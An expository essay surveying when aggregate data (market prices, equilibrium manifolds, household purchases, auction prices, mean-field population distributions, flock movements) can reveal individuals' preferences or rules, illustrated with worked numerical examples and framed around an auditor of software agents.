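Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon showed that individual utility maximisation places almost no restrictions on aggregate excess demand. Over any range of prices that stays away from zero, any smooth function that depends only on relative prices and satisfies Walras' law is the aggregate excess demand of some group of utility-maximising traders. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace how the result grew stronger. Mantel first needed twice as many traders as goods, and Debreu reduced this to the same number. Mantel then showed that all the traders could have *homothetic* preferences, meaning that at given prices each divides its budget among goods in the same proportions however rich it is.

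With two goods, this means that two traders with ordinary preferences could produce any smooth curve of excess demand for good 1 over a range of relative prices such as 0.1 to 10. The curve could even rise as the good gets more expensive, or cross zero at five different prices.

The construction works because individual excess demand is very flexible. Suppose that at some price a trader wants to give up one unit of good 2 for two units of good 1. Multiplying both amounts by any positive factor that varies smoothly with relative prices still gives the excess demand of some utility maximiser. This flexibility also lets many different groups of traders produce the same total, so the feasible set of individual objectives is very large for an auditor who knows only how aggregate excess demand varies with prices.

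Sonnenschein had also asked about *market demand*, where shoppers have fixed money incomes instead of endowments. This question took another 25 years to answer, because a shopper with 100 dollars must spend 100 dollars, so we can't freely rescale its purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland (1999), in *Aggregation and Market Demand*, proved that the answer is much the same. If there are at least as many shoppers as goods, any function that satisfies Walras' law is the market demand of some group of utility maximisers, even if the distribution of income among them is fixed in advance. If we can also choose how their incomes vary with prices, half as many shoppers are enough.

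This second result is more limited than the one for excess demand. It holds only near given prices, and the function must be analytic, a very strong form of smoothness. Sonnenschein had found a function that no group of shoppers could produce across all prices, because shoppers cannot buy negative quantities.

The groups in these constructions may be unusual, with preferences chosen to produce the required total demand. In 1983, Werner Hildenbrand considered a more regular population. He showed that if everyone has the same preferences and each income level contains fewer people than the one below it, total demand moves in the opposite direction to prices, even if some individuals buy more of a good when its price rises. Chiappori and Ekeland's survey reports that British and French data on family spending seem to support this kind of regularity. It helps to predict the market, but it comes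 from an assumption about the population and does not show what any particular trader wants.

### What changes when endowments are visible

In *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002) quote Kenneth Arrow's 1991 conclusion that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications" and argue that it is too pessimistic. They point out that nobody observes an excess demand function, because trade takes place at equilibrium prices, where excess demand is zero. But an observer can see how equilibrium prices move when endowments change, for example after a bad harvest on one farm. The set of all combinations of endowments and equilibrium prices is called the *equilibrium manifold*.

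A market with two traders and two goods shows how much endowments can add. Trader 1 spends a share a₁ of its wealth on good 1 and the rest on good 2, and trader 2 spends a share a₂ on good 1. Let good 2 cost 1 and good 1 cost p. Write e for a trader's endowment, so that e₁₂ is trader 1's stock of good 2. Spending on good 1 must equal the value of all the good 1 there is, which gives

p = (a₁e₁₂ + a₂e₂₂) / ((1 − a₁)e₁₁ + (1 − a₂)e₂₁)

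The table compares a market where the shares are 0.2 and 0.6 with one where both are 0.4.

| Endowments | Price if shares are 0.2 and 0.6 | Price if shares are 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of each good per trader | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Trader 1 also gets a second unit of good 2 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Trader 2 gets the extra unit instead | 1.167 | 1.000 |
| The traders split the extra unit equally | 1.000 | 1.000 |

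The observer can work out from the first row that the shares add up to 0.8, but not what each share is. If the price rises to 0.833 in the second row, then (0.8 + a₁)/1.2 = 0.833, so a₁ is 0.2 and a₂ is 0.6. The observer has recovered each named trader's objective without seeing either of them buy anything.

The observer needs to know which trader received the extra unit. If the traders always split the goods equally, the price depends only on the sum of their shares, so changing the totals would not distinguish the two markets. Chiappori and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If there are at least as many traders as goods, and the observer records only total endowments and prices, then near any given total, almost any sufficiently smooth relationship between total endowments and prices is consistent with some group of utility maximisers who share the goods equally.

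### From prices to preferences

The shares in the example were easy to find because the observer already knew that each trader spends a fixed share on each good. Chiappori and colleagues show that an observer can often recover traders' preferences without knowing their form, using only small changes in endowments. They derive income effects from prices, demand from income effects, and preferences from demand.

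An *income effect* is the change in a trader's purchases of a good when the trader becomes slightly richer. To find it, the observer needs two kinds of changes in endowments. The first is a swap that leaves the trader's wealth unchanged, such as a little more of good 1 for good 2 of equal value. The trader still wants the same bundle as before, so only the supply has changed. Prices must move until the traders together absorb the extra good 1. In the market with shares of 0.2 and 0.6, the price of good 1 falls at a rate of 0.556 per unit swapped. For small changes, a price rise of 0.556 therefore corresponds to one unit of excess demand.

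The other change is to give one trader a little more of good 2. When trader 1 receives it, the price of good 1 rises at a rate of 0.167 per unit of good 2, so the gift must have raised demand for good 1 by 0.167/0.556, or 0.3 units per unit of good 2. At a price of 0.667, those 0.3 units cost 0.2, so trader 1 spends a fifth of any extra wealth on good 1. A gift to trader 2 raises the price at a rate of 0.5, and by the same calculation trader 2 spends three fifths of any extra wealth on good 1.

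This step also tests the model's assumption that each trader's demand depends only on prices and that trader's own wealth. If the assumption holds, a swap that leaves wealth unchanged should move prices by the same amount whichever trader receives it.

Income effects show how much more of each good a trader would buy if it were richer, but not how much it buys now. Slutsky symmetry can supply the missing amounts. Let x_j be the quantity of good j that the trader buys, m_j its income effect, p_j the price and y the trader's wealth. Differentiating the symmetry condition with respect to wealth gives

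∂m_k/∂p_j − ∂m_j/∂p_k = x_k ∂m_j/∂y − x_j ∂m_k/∂y

The observer knows everything in this equation except the quantities x_j and x_k. Differentiating again with respect to wealth gives a second equation in the same two unknowns. Together, the two equations usually determine both quantities. The quantities of the other goods then follow from the first equation, with each good in turn replacing j or k.

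Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1977 that a complete demand function determines preferences, meaning a ranking of bundles, if those preferences are regular enough. Any utility function that ranks the bundles in the same order leads to the same choices, so the number it assigns to each bundle can't be identified.

The middle step fails if the unknown quantities drop out of the equations. With homothetic preferences, for example, income effects do not change with wealth, so both terms on the right-hand side are zero. The theorem therefore requires the income effect of every good to vary with wealth, and to vary differently for at least two goods. It also requires at least three goods, because with only two, Slutsky symmetry holds automatically and adds no information. Economists call preferences *generically* identifiable when they can be identified outside such special cases.

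### Why the two-trader example works

The two-trader market does not meet these conditions because it has only two goods and its traders have homothetic preferences. The observer could recover the shares only by assuming that each trader spends a fixed share of its wealth on each good.

*Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) gives a construction that shows what can go wrong without that assumption. Suppose we change the market where both shares are 0.4 so that trader 2 needs half a unit of good 1 before it wants anything else, and spends 40% of its remaining wealth on good 1. Trader 1, conversely, behaves as though it already had an extra half unit of good 1, so it counts that half unit's value as wealth and buys half a unit less than it otherwise would.

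The quirks cancel exactly, so every price in the last column of the table stays the same, but the trades change. If each trader starts with one unit of each good, traders with fixed shares of 0.4 keep what they have, while in the alternative market trader 1 sells 0.3 units of good 1 to trader 2. An auditor who saw only endowments and prices could not tell whether anyone had traded.

### How much of the market must the observer see?

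The alternative explanation breaks down if trader 2 becomes very poor. Once its wealth is less than the cost of half a unit of good 1, it could satisfy the formula only by buying a negative amount of good 2. Extreme situations can therefore rule out explanations that fit ordinary ones, and this led to a dispute about which situations an observer can reasonably expect to see.

Balasko (2004), in *The equilibrium manifold keeps the memory of individual demand functions*, recovers every trader's demand from the complete equilibrium manifold. If all endowments but one shrink to nothing, the remaining trader's demand is the whole market's demand. This argument does not require demand to be continuous or traders to maximise anything, but an auditor is unlikely to see a market in which only one trader has an endowment. Chiappori and colleagues had regarded the global problem as easy because endowments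 can be shrunk in this way, and concentrated on small changes around a situation in which every trader consumes some of every good.

Balasko objected in turn that their proof implicitly requires analytic preferences. That would be a serious weakness, because an analytic function's behaviour in any small region determines it everywhere else. Much of what seemed to come from the data could then come from the assumption.

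In *Identification of Preferences from Market Data*, Carvajal and Riascos (2005) report both objections and give a proof that avoids them. At equilibrium, total demand equals the total endowment, so an observer can compare situations in which prices and everyone else's wealth are the same but one trader's wealth differs. Any difference in total demand must come from that trader, which reveals how its demand varies with wealth. Slutsky symmetry again supplies the missing amounts. The proof requires utility functions to be four-times differentiable, which is a much weaker condition than being analytic, and it works without observing traders whose wealth is close to zero. It still requires at least three goods and income effects that vary enough with wealth.

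Matzkin (2005), *Identification of consumers' preferences when their choices are unobservable*, gives general conditions for recovering preferences from the equilibrium manifold. Carvajal and Riascos credit it with finding the largest class of economies in which identification is possible, and Kübler and colleagues describe it as a global version of the 2004 result. Matzkin also shows that when consumers' preferences vary at random and there are two goods, the joint distribution of prices and endowments can, under further conditions, identify the distribution of each consumer's preferences.

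These results may be hard to use in a large market. Chiappori and colleagues acknowledge that one person's endowment affects prices less as the economy grows. In a market like the example but with 1,000 traders and an average share of 0.4, giving one trader a unit of good 2 raises the price of good 1 by 0.0003 if that trader's share is 0.2 and by 0.001 if it is 0.6. Ordinary noise would hide the difference. Chiappori and colleagues suggest studying villages, where researchers can record each family's crops, or large economies with a few uniform classes of people. But the effects are larger in a small market partly because each trader has more influence on prices, and a trader who notices this may stop taking prices as given.

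### A test with two days of data

So far the observer has known how prices respond to every small change in endowments. Real records contain a finite number of days. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, derive a list of polynomial inequalities that prices, individual incomes and total endowments must satisfy if they come from an exchange economy in equilibrium. Even two days can be enough to reject that explanation:

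| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of goods 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Trader 1's endowment of each | 5 and 2 | 2 and 5 |
| Trader 2's endowment of each | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 |

Trader 1 has wealth of 12 on both days. On Monday the market has only 3 units of good 2, so the trader must spend at least 9 on good 1. Whatever bundle it chose on Monday would have cost at most 10.5 on Tuesday, and by the same reasoning, its Tuesday bundle would have cost at most 10.5 on Monday. On each day it could have bought the other day's bundle and had money left over. It must therefore prefer Monday's bundle to Tuesday's and Tuesday's to Monday's, which is impossible if its preferences are stable.

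The contradiction disappears if the auditor knows only the total amounts of goods 1 and 2, which were 10 and 3 on Monday and 3 and 10 on Tuesday. Perhaps trader 1 cares only about good 1 and owned all of it, while trader 2 cares only about good 2 and owned all of that. Neither would then want to trade at any price, so any prices would be equilibrium prices.

Kübler and colleagues go beyond testing and ask what a finite record reveals about preferences. Suppose a trader strictly prefers one bundle to another. If the observations gradually cover all the combinations of prices and incomes in some region, and the conditions for identification hold, then after a finite number of observations, all preferences that fit the data rank the two bundles as the trader does. The observer can't know in advance how many observations this will take, and any finite record leaves the ranking of some pairs undecided.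 The observer can also find prices at which the market would nearly clear for endowments not in the record. Exact equilibrium prices are harder to predict, because slight differences in preferences can change them a lot.

The theory assumes accurate data and stable tastes. Kübler and colleagues say their results cannot be applied directly in empirical work. They consider the results valuable for showing where measurement could succeed at all.

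### Members of an efficient group

A household's shopping is also an aggregate outcome. An observer may know what a couple buys at various prices but not who consumes what. In *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) ask when such purchases reveal each member's preferences and how the group makes decisions. They assume the group is *efficient*, meaning that no other affordable choice would make all its members better off. Such a group behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights reflect each member's power and may change with prices and income.

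If we assume only that a household's decisions are efficient, infinitely many combinations of preferences and weights could lead to the same purchases. Chiappori and Ekeland show that, outside special cases, this ambiguity is resolved if each member has at least one good they do not consume. An earlier version, *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (2005), required each member to be the only consumer of some good. For a couple, these conditions are the same. If only she wears women's clothes and only he wears men's clothes, purchases of each show how the household responds to one member's needs.

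How much the observer can recover also depends on whether members share the goods. If all the goods benefit everyone, as heating does, the observer in the 2005 version can identify both the preferences and the weights, provided that each member also has an exclusive good. If members consume everything separately, how they divide their income remains partly ambiguous. This ambiguity depends on the prices of the goods that several of them consume, and it doesn't affect conclusions about who gains or loses from a change in prices or income.

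If the weights on members' utilities never change, the group behaves like a single person, and its purchases cannot reveal the members' separate utilities. Researchers therefore look for events that shift power within a household without changing anyone's tastes, such as a change in divorce law. They must also know which goods only one member consumes, and who that member is.

The efficiency assumption has some support from household data. Chiappori and Ekeland's 2011 survey reports that several studies strongly reject Slutsky symmetry for families of more than one person but not for people living alone. Couples do satisfy a weaker condition that efficiency implies for a group of two. Efficiency is less plausible for rival sellers, since competition usually leaves them with less profit than they could earn by cooperating.

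### What auction prices reveal

Auctions have fixed rules, which can make prices much more informative. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because a lower bid could only lose you the item at a price you would have been glad to pay, and a higher bid could only make you pay more than it is worth to you. Athey and Haile (2002), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, note that an ascending auction works the same way if bidders have people or software bid for them up to a preset limit.

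Suppose two bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, and an observer sees only the price in each of many auctions. The price is the lower of the two values. It is 10 or more only if both values are, so if F is the fraction of values below 10,

fraction of prices below 10 = 1 − (1 − F)²

If half of all prices are below 10, then (1 − F)² is 0.5 and F is 0.29, so 29% of values are below 10. Repeating the calculation at every price gives the whole distribution of values. Athey and Haile prove that this works for any known number of bidders, and that the observer need not assume a shape for the distribution.

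The inference depends heavily on the number of bidders. With three, the price is the middle value, so the same record would mean that half of all values are below 10. The model can also be tested if the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to their values, because prices from two-bidder and three-bidder auctions should then imply the same distribution of values.

The result gives the distribution of bidders' values, but not the value of a particular bidder. If yesterday's price was 12, one bidder valued the item at 12 and the other at 12 or more, but the observer cannot tell which was which. An observer who knows the price and winner of each auction can recover each bidder's distribution, even if these distributions differ, as long as the bidders' values are independent and cover the same range.

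The assumption that bidders' values are independent is the one most likely to cause errors. Suppose the price is 10 in every auction. If the values are independent, they must all be 10, since otherwise both bidders would sometimes value the item at more than 10. But if the values are related, one bidder might always value the item at 10 and the other at 50, with the roles changing at random. The observer can't distinguish these cases because the winner's value never affects the price. Athey and Haile prove that private values with unrestricted correlation can't be identified from any incomplete set of bids. Software agents that rely on the same model or data could easily have related values.

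Information about the bidders can solve this problem, just as endowments did in the exchange economy. In a construction auction, for example, the observer might know how far each company is from the site. Suppose each company's value is the sum of a component that depends on its distance and a private component that does not. Athey and Haile show that the observer can then use prices and distances to recover the joint distribution of the private components, including any correlation between them. The theorem requires distances to vary enough that the distance components can take any combination of values across the companies, however high or low.

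In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. If their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, an observer can still recover that distribution from the winning bids, but only by working out how much the bidders held back. Athey and Haile assume throughout that bidders play an equilibrium. An agent that habitually bids 20% too low would look like an agent with lower values, even to an observer who could see its individual bids.

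## Does the distribution of a large population reveal its members' rewards?

In a market with 1,000 traders, one trader's endowment barely affects the price. Individual preferences are therefore hard to recover from the price, but a large population is easier to model because each agent can treat the rest as a crowd it cannot influence. Mean field games, which two groups of mathematicians introduced independently in 2006, are based on this simplification.

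### How a mean field game works

Imagine a very large number of sellers' agents, each listing goods daily on marketplace A or B. An agent's state is the marketplace it is on, and its action is to stay or move. The mean field is the share of agents on each marketplace. An agent's earnings may depend on these shares, since a crowded marketplace leaves fewer customers for each seller. All agents have the same reward function and follow the same policy.

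A policy and a sequence of distributions form an equilibrium if they meet two conditions, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, call agent rationality and population consistency. Rationality means that the policy is a best response to the distributions. Consistency means that the distributions are the ones that result when everyone follows the policy. The following equation moves the distribution forward by one step:

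μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a|s) P(s′|s, a, μₜ)

Here μₜ(s) is the share of agents in state s at time t, πₜ(a|s) is the probability that an agent in state s takes action a, and P(s′|s, a, μₜ) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. Suppose 70% of agents are on A today and the rest are on B. If 10% of the agents on A switch to B tonight and 20% of those on B switch to A, the share on A tomorrow is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

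### Staying or swapping

Suppose an auditor sees half the agents on A and half on B every day. Every agent may be staying where it is, or the two halves may be trading places every night. The forward equation gives a share on A of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in the first case and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the second.

The rewards behind these policies are opposites. When the marketplaces are equally good, staying is the best response if moving lowers an agent's reward by 1, and moving every night is the best response if each move earns a joining bonus of 1. An auditor who sees only the distribution cannot tell whether agents are avoiding moves or seeking them.

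Many other policies fit too, since the split stays even whenever the same fraction of agents leaves each marketplace. With n states, an agent that can move anywhere has n(n − 1) independent moving probabilities, but the next day's distribution gives only n − 1 independent equations. With ten states, there are 90 unknowns and 9 equations.

An uneven start would help. If 70% of agents begin on A, the share on A the next day is still 70% if everyone stays, but 30% if everyone swaps. The inference is this simple because the reward in the example does not depend on how the population is distributed. In most mean field games it does, so a different starting distribution also changes the policy that the auditor is trying to infer. Even if the auditor knew the policy fully, more than one reward could explain it, as with a single agent.

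### When the distribution does reveal the policy

A distribution can reveal more if the observer knows enough about how agents move. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies agents whose states respond linearly to their actions and to random noise, and whose costs are quadratic. The population then keeps a normal distribution, so its mean and covariance describe it completely. The observer sees how the mean and covariance change over time and knows how actions and noise affect the agents' states.

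For example, an auditor can infer how agents weigh accuracy against effort without following any of them. Suppose each agent keeps its seller's stock near a common target. Random sales and returns add 2 to the variance of the stock levels each day. If each agent closes the gap to the target at a rate k per day, this removes 2k times the variance daily. If the variance holds steady at 4, then 8k = 2, so k is 0.25. If agents minimise q times the squared gap plus r times the squared effort, then far from any deadline k is the square root of q/r, so q is a sixteenth of r.

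In more dimensions, Lambrecht and Laurière prove that an observer can recover the policy for the observed starting points if a matrix meets a rank condition. Even then, the costs remain ambiguous. Suppose each agent also keeps its price near a target, and this task does not interact with managing stock. Multiplying both the penalty and the effort cost of the pricing task by ten would not change the agent's behavior. An observer therefore can't tell from the data how much the agent cares about price compared with stock, which would matter if it ever had to sacrifice one for the other. Lambrecht and Laurière prove a more general version of this result and give a method for finding one set of costs that fits the data.

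A similar model can sometimes distinguish self-interest from cooperation. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026), a regulator makes everyone pay a charge based on the population's average use of a shared resource. A self-interested agent ignores this charge because no single agent can change the average. A cooperative agent takes it into account and adjusts its effort by an amount that does not depend on its own state. The model also allows any degree of cooperation between these two.

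Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi show that a regulator can infer the cost of effort from how an agent's effort varies with its own state, and then infer the degree of altruism from the adjustment common to all agents. The regulator set the charges, so it knows them and can use them to fix the scale of the costs. The theorem assumes that the regulator observes the agents' policy. But because the model has only one dimension, a regulator that also knows the noise level could infer the policy from the population's mean and variance over time. The method fails if the population's mean starts at zero, because the common adjustment is then zero for every degree of altruism.

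### Treating the population as one decision-maker

An observer can avoid modelling individual agents by treating the population as a single decision-maker, as Jiachen Yang and colleagues did in 2018. The decision-maker's state is the whole distribution, its action is a policy for everyone, and its reward is the average reward. Single-agent methods then apply directly. Chen and colleagues showed that this works in general only if the agents cooperate, because a single decision-maker accounts for how its policy changes the distribution, whereas a self-interested agent takes the distribution as given.

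The two marketplaces show how large the error can be. Suppose an agent earns 10 − 10x on A when a share x of agents list there, and an unknown amount b on B. The auditor sees 40% of agents on A. Self-interested agents spread out until both marketplaces pay the same, so b is 6. A planner maximising average earnings would also count the income that each extra listing on A takes from the other agents there. It would choose a 40% share only if b = 10 − 20x, which is 2 when x = 0.4.

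If the agents are self-interested, the planner model badly underestimates what B is worth. It also predicts that the share on A will fall to 35% if A introduces a fee of 1, when the share will fall to 30%.

The planner's optimum is not always a Nash equilibrium, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a particular one. With b = 6, for example, the planner would put 20% of agents on A, where each would earn 8, and any agent on B would gain by moving to A.

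To measure the bias, they simulated five populations of 100 agents over 50 steps. The agents followed a Nash equilibrium in three populations and the cooperative optimum in the other two. They compared the population-level method with their own, which looks for a reward under which each agent's policy is a best response to the observed distribution. After learning a reward with each method, they changed how actions affected states and computed the cooperative optimum under the learned and the true rewards. The table gives the average difference between the two resulting policies over ten runs (zero is a perfect match).

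| Simulated population | Behaviour | Population-level method | Individual-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms investing in quality | Self-interested | 1.130 | 0.305 |
| Malware spread | Self-interested | 1.466 | 0.411 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Self-interested | 7.550 | 7.089 |
| Virus infection | Cooperative | 1.892 | 1.544 |
| Choosing left or right | Cooperative | 0.734 | 0.683 |

The investment results support the theory most clearly. The gap between the methods is as wide for malware, but the population-level results there varied greatly between runs. In rock-paper-scissors, the methods did almost equally badly. In a separate battle game with 64 agents on each side, the individual-level method was again more accurate when agents pursued their own rewards. It also needed fewer plays of each game, because one play with 100 agents provides 100 individual trajectories but only one population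 trajectory.

Even the population-level method received the agents' average policy as well as their distribution, so this experiment did not test what the distribution alone can reveal. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the individual-level method's solutions include the true reward, but they acknowledge that there may be other solutions.

Their investment model shows why. Each firm's reward includes a penalty that grows with the average quality of all firms' products. No firm can change this average by itself, so self-interested firms behave the same way however large the penalty is, and an observer cannot infer its size from their behaviour. The stag hunters' choices had the same limitation.

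### Maximum-entropy methods

More recent methods choose the policy with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) develops one for populations whose distribution stays constant and whose agents discount future rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* adapts the approach to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In both, a policy fits if it keeps the observed distribution unchanged and reproduces the average values of certain *features*, quantities that depend on agents' states and actions.

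The features are essential. In the stay-or-swap example, an auditor who knew only that the split was even would have to consider every policy with equal moving rates. The one with the highest entropy has half the agents moving each night, which is equally wrong whether everyone stays or everyone swaps. If the auditor also knew the fraction of agents that moved, the method would find the right policy in either case.

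Both methods therefore need more than the distribution. They assume that the observer knows the feature averages, and they propose estimating these from individual trajectories of states and actions. But complete trajectories may not be necessary. In this example, a marketplace that published only the total number of sellers joining and leaving each day would supply the missing feature without identifying anyone.

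Anahtarci and colleagues tested their method on a simulated traffic game in which drivers' preferences reversed from one state to another. The error in the recovered policy was less than a tenth of the error from a simpler reward model with about as many parameters. The 2026 method also closely reproduced the policies in simulations of malware spread and consumer choice. These results show that policies were recovered, but not that rewards were.

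A constant distribution creates a further problem, because the observer sees how agents respond to only one level of crowding. Let x be the share of agents who sell on marketplace A. When that share is 40%, A pays 6 if its payoff is 10 − 10x, and also if its payoff is always 6. If B also pays 6, both payoff rules explain the observed split, but their predictions differ greatly if many new sellers arrive.

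### Uniqueness theorems and the data they need

To find out how rewards depend on the crowd, an observer needs to see different crowds. Mathematicians have studied this problem mainly for agents that move continuously through space. Each agent pays for its effort, a running cost F that depends on its position and the density of agents there, and a final cost G. In a common version, two equations describe the equilibrium:

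−∂u/∂t − Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m)

∂m/∂t − Δm − div(m∇u) = 0

Here m is the density of agents and u(x, t) is the *value function*, the total cost an agent at position x and time t expects from then on. The first equation determines u, backward in time from the final cost. The second describes how m changes forward in time as each agent moves in the direction that decreases u fastest. The terms with Δ represent random movement.

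*Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (Liu, Mou and Zhang, 2022) proves that the value function at the start can determine both F and G. *On an Inverse Boundary Problem for Mean Field Games* (Liu and Zhang, 2022) recovers F from a different set of measurements. *Unique determination of cost functions in a multipopulation mean field game model* (Ren, Soedjak and Wang, 2025) extends the theory to several populations with different costs.

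| Theorem | What the observer measures | What this determines | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Mou and Zhang | Value function at the start, at every position | F and G, if F does not change over time | Both costs are zero at zero density |
| Liu and Zhang | Value function and density at the edges of a region, plus the starting value function and final density inside it | F in that region | F is zero and G is constant at a uniform density of 1 |
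| Ren and colleagues, all populations | Every population's value function at the start | Every population's F and G | All costs are zero at zero density |
| Ren and colleagues, one population | One population's value function at the start | All costs in two special cases | All costs are zero at zero density |

The most demanding requirement is the number of starting distributions. The first two theorems use measurements for every sufficiently smooth starting distribution. Ren and colleagues need measurements for every sufficiently small and smooth starting distribution of all the populations, even when they measure only one population's value function.

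The proof by Liu, Mou and Zhang shows why so many are necessary. It starts with an empty space and adds a few agents. At first order, these agents spread out at random, as if there were no game, so the change in the value function shows how costs respond to a small density. Adding two small groups at once reveals the second-order response, and so on. The theorem assumes that costs are a power series in the density, so these responses determine the costs at every density. Balasko criticised a similar assumption in the work on exchange economies.

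The normalisation rules out choices of F and G that no measurement of total cost could distinguish. For example, in a ten-hour game, adding 1 per hour to the running cost F and subtracting 10 from the terminal cost G changes neither behaviour nor total costs. Requiring F and G to be zero at zero density excludes this change. Liu, Mou and Zhang also construct two running costs that vary with position and time. The second varies twice as steeply with position as the first, yet the total expected cost is zero from every starting point under both.

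Liu and Zhang object that expanding around an empty population is physically unrealistic, and instead expand around an evenly spread one. *Reconstructing a state-independent cost function in a mean-field game model* (2024) also requires a proper probability distribution, and recovers a running cost that does not depend on position.

The most surprising results use data on only one population, and they cover two special cases. The first is simple because all the populations have the same cost functions. In the second, costs differ between populations but don't depend on position, and there is no final cost. If every population is evenly spread, nobody has a reason to move, so population 1's total cost is its running cost multiplied by the length of the game. Repeating this at different densities reveals population 1's running cost.

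The observer can then start with uneven distributions. Population 2's costs affect how it moves, and its movements change the densities that affect population 1. Ren and colleagues prove that population 1's total costs therefore determine the running costs of all the populations, provided population 1's own cost responds to small changes in each population's density. Without interaction, data on one population could not reveal another's costs. Ren and colleagues leave open what happens if costs differ between populations and depend on position.

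An auditor is unlikely to have any of these datasets. Accounts might show every seller's total profit, but this would be the value function only if agents maximised profit, and whether they do is what the auditor wants to find out. Lambrecht and Laurière also call the assumption of access to the value function restrictive. Nor can an auditor restart a market from every possible distribution. A developer could do that in a simulator, but one who can calculate the agents' total reward usually knows the reward function already. The theorems are more relevant to someone who sees total bills but not how they break down.

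Research on other kinds of data is at an early stage, and *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games* (Liu, Lo and Zhang, 2025) describes the field as still in its infancy. The book includes stability results that use a single measurement, which is closer to what an auditor might have, but its general dataset still combines the value function with the population density.

### What identical agents contribute

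Nearly all of these results assume that every agent has the same objective. This reduces the problem to inferring one policy. It also lets an observer pool records without knowing which agent produced each one, since every record is evidence about the same policy. The multipopulation theorems allow objectives to differ between populations, but agents within each population are still identical, and the observer must know each population's starting distribution.

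If the agents aren't identical, the pooled record can be misleading. Suppose that every night, half the agents on each marketplace move. If the agents are identical, each moves half the time, perhaps because it has no preference about where it lists. But the distribution and the number of moves would be the same if half the agents strongly preferred to stay and never moved, while the other half moved every night to collect the bonus. Following even a few agents for several nights would distinguish the two cases.

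The stock-keeping example has the same weakness. If all agents share a target, a steady variance of 4 means that they close the gap at a rate of 0.25 per day. But the variance would also be 4 if they closed it at a rate of 1 per day, which would hold the variance around each target at 1, and the targets themselves were normally distributed with a variance of 3. The population would have the same distribution every day, yet the agents would care 16 times as much about their targets, relative to effort, as the auditor had inferred. The auditor could detect the mistake after a shock that changed everyone's stock by the same amount, because the average would recover half the change in 0.7 days instead of 2.8.

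## Do the movements of a flock or crowd reveal the rule each member follows?

Biologists who study flocks and schools have a problem much like the auditor's. They can watch a thousand starlings turn together, but they want to know how each bird responds to its neighbours. Inferring this interaction rule from the group's movement is called *inverse modelling* of collective behaviour. Most of this research infers only the rule, which is a policy rather than an objective.

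### One pattern, many rules

Simulated animals can form realistic flocks by following simple rules, such as "turn towards your neighbours" or "face the way they face". Mann (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Identifying Interaction Rules in Moving Animal Groups*, explains why this makes it harder to infer which rule a group's members follow. Moving groups seem to settle into only a few patterns: a disordered swarm, a rotating ring called a mill, or a group that travels in one direction. Many different rules lead to each pattern, so seeing a mill eliminates few of them. Measuring the group's size and average alignment doesn't help much, because many rules can match those too. Even inorganic rods can move as a coherent group just by bumping into one another.

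Mann therefore looks at the small movements of each individual. He simulated 25 particles, each of which chose its next heading by adding three arrows. The first pointed along its current heading, the second in its neighbours' average direction of travel, and the third towards their centre. The lengths of the second and third arrows set the strengths of alignment and attraction. A particle's neighbours were all the particles within a certain radius, except those in a blind area behind it. Each new heading also included a random error.

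For any proposed strengths, radius and blind angle, an observer can calculate the heading each particle should have taken and how probable its actual heading was. Mann's method first treats a broad range of values as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the values that best predict the headings. Ten time steps from a random starting arrangement (250 observations) were enough to estimate the parameters reliably.

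The method could also distinguish rules that produce the same pattern. Mann simulated mills with and without alignment, and the evidence increasingly favoured the correct rule as he added observations. The same happened when he compared particles that respond to all others within a fixed distance with particles that respond to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. These tests were favourable to the method because the true rule was always among the candidates.

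The method can still fail when measurements are poor. Mann could learn nothing useful once the random error in headings exceeded about 90 degrees. Recording too often also made the estimated attraction and alignment too weak if particles changed course only on some time steps but the observer assumed that they did so on every step. Similarly, a pricing agent that reconsiders its price once a week would look less responsive in daily data than it really is. Mann removed most of the bias by estimating the update rate along with the other parameters.

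### Two hundred ducks

Lukeman, Li and Edelstein-Keshet (2010), in *Inferring individual rules from collective behavior*, applied inverse modelling to surf scoters, sea ducks that gather in large flocks on the water. These flocks are flat, so the birds rarely hide one another from a camera above. Over two weeks in Vancouver, the researchers photographed 13 sequences of movement at three frames per second, with up to 200 birds in a frame. They reconstructed more than 75,000 positions and tracked each bird between frames to calculate its speed and heading.

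A bird's nearest neighbour was 1.45 body lengths away on average, and neighbours at about that distance were most often directly in front or behind. Birds beside each other swam nearly parallel, and their headings differed more the further apart they were. If the birds had been parallel only because they were all swimming to the same feeding site, distance would have made no difference. This evidence that birds align with their neighbours requires individual headings, which a map of the flock's density would not contain.

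Lukeman and his co-authors then simulated flocks under a series of rules and compared the average arrangement of neighbours with the real one.

| Simulated rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Move away from close neighbours and towards distant ones | Correct distances, but no preference for neighbours in front or behind |
| The same, plus alignment | Better, but still without the preference |
| Alignment version with a blind area behind each bird | Too many neighbours at the sides |
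| Alignment version with stronger responses to the front | Empty space around each bird became an ellipse instead of a circle |
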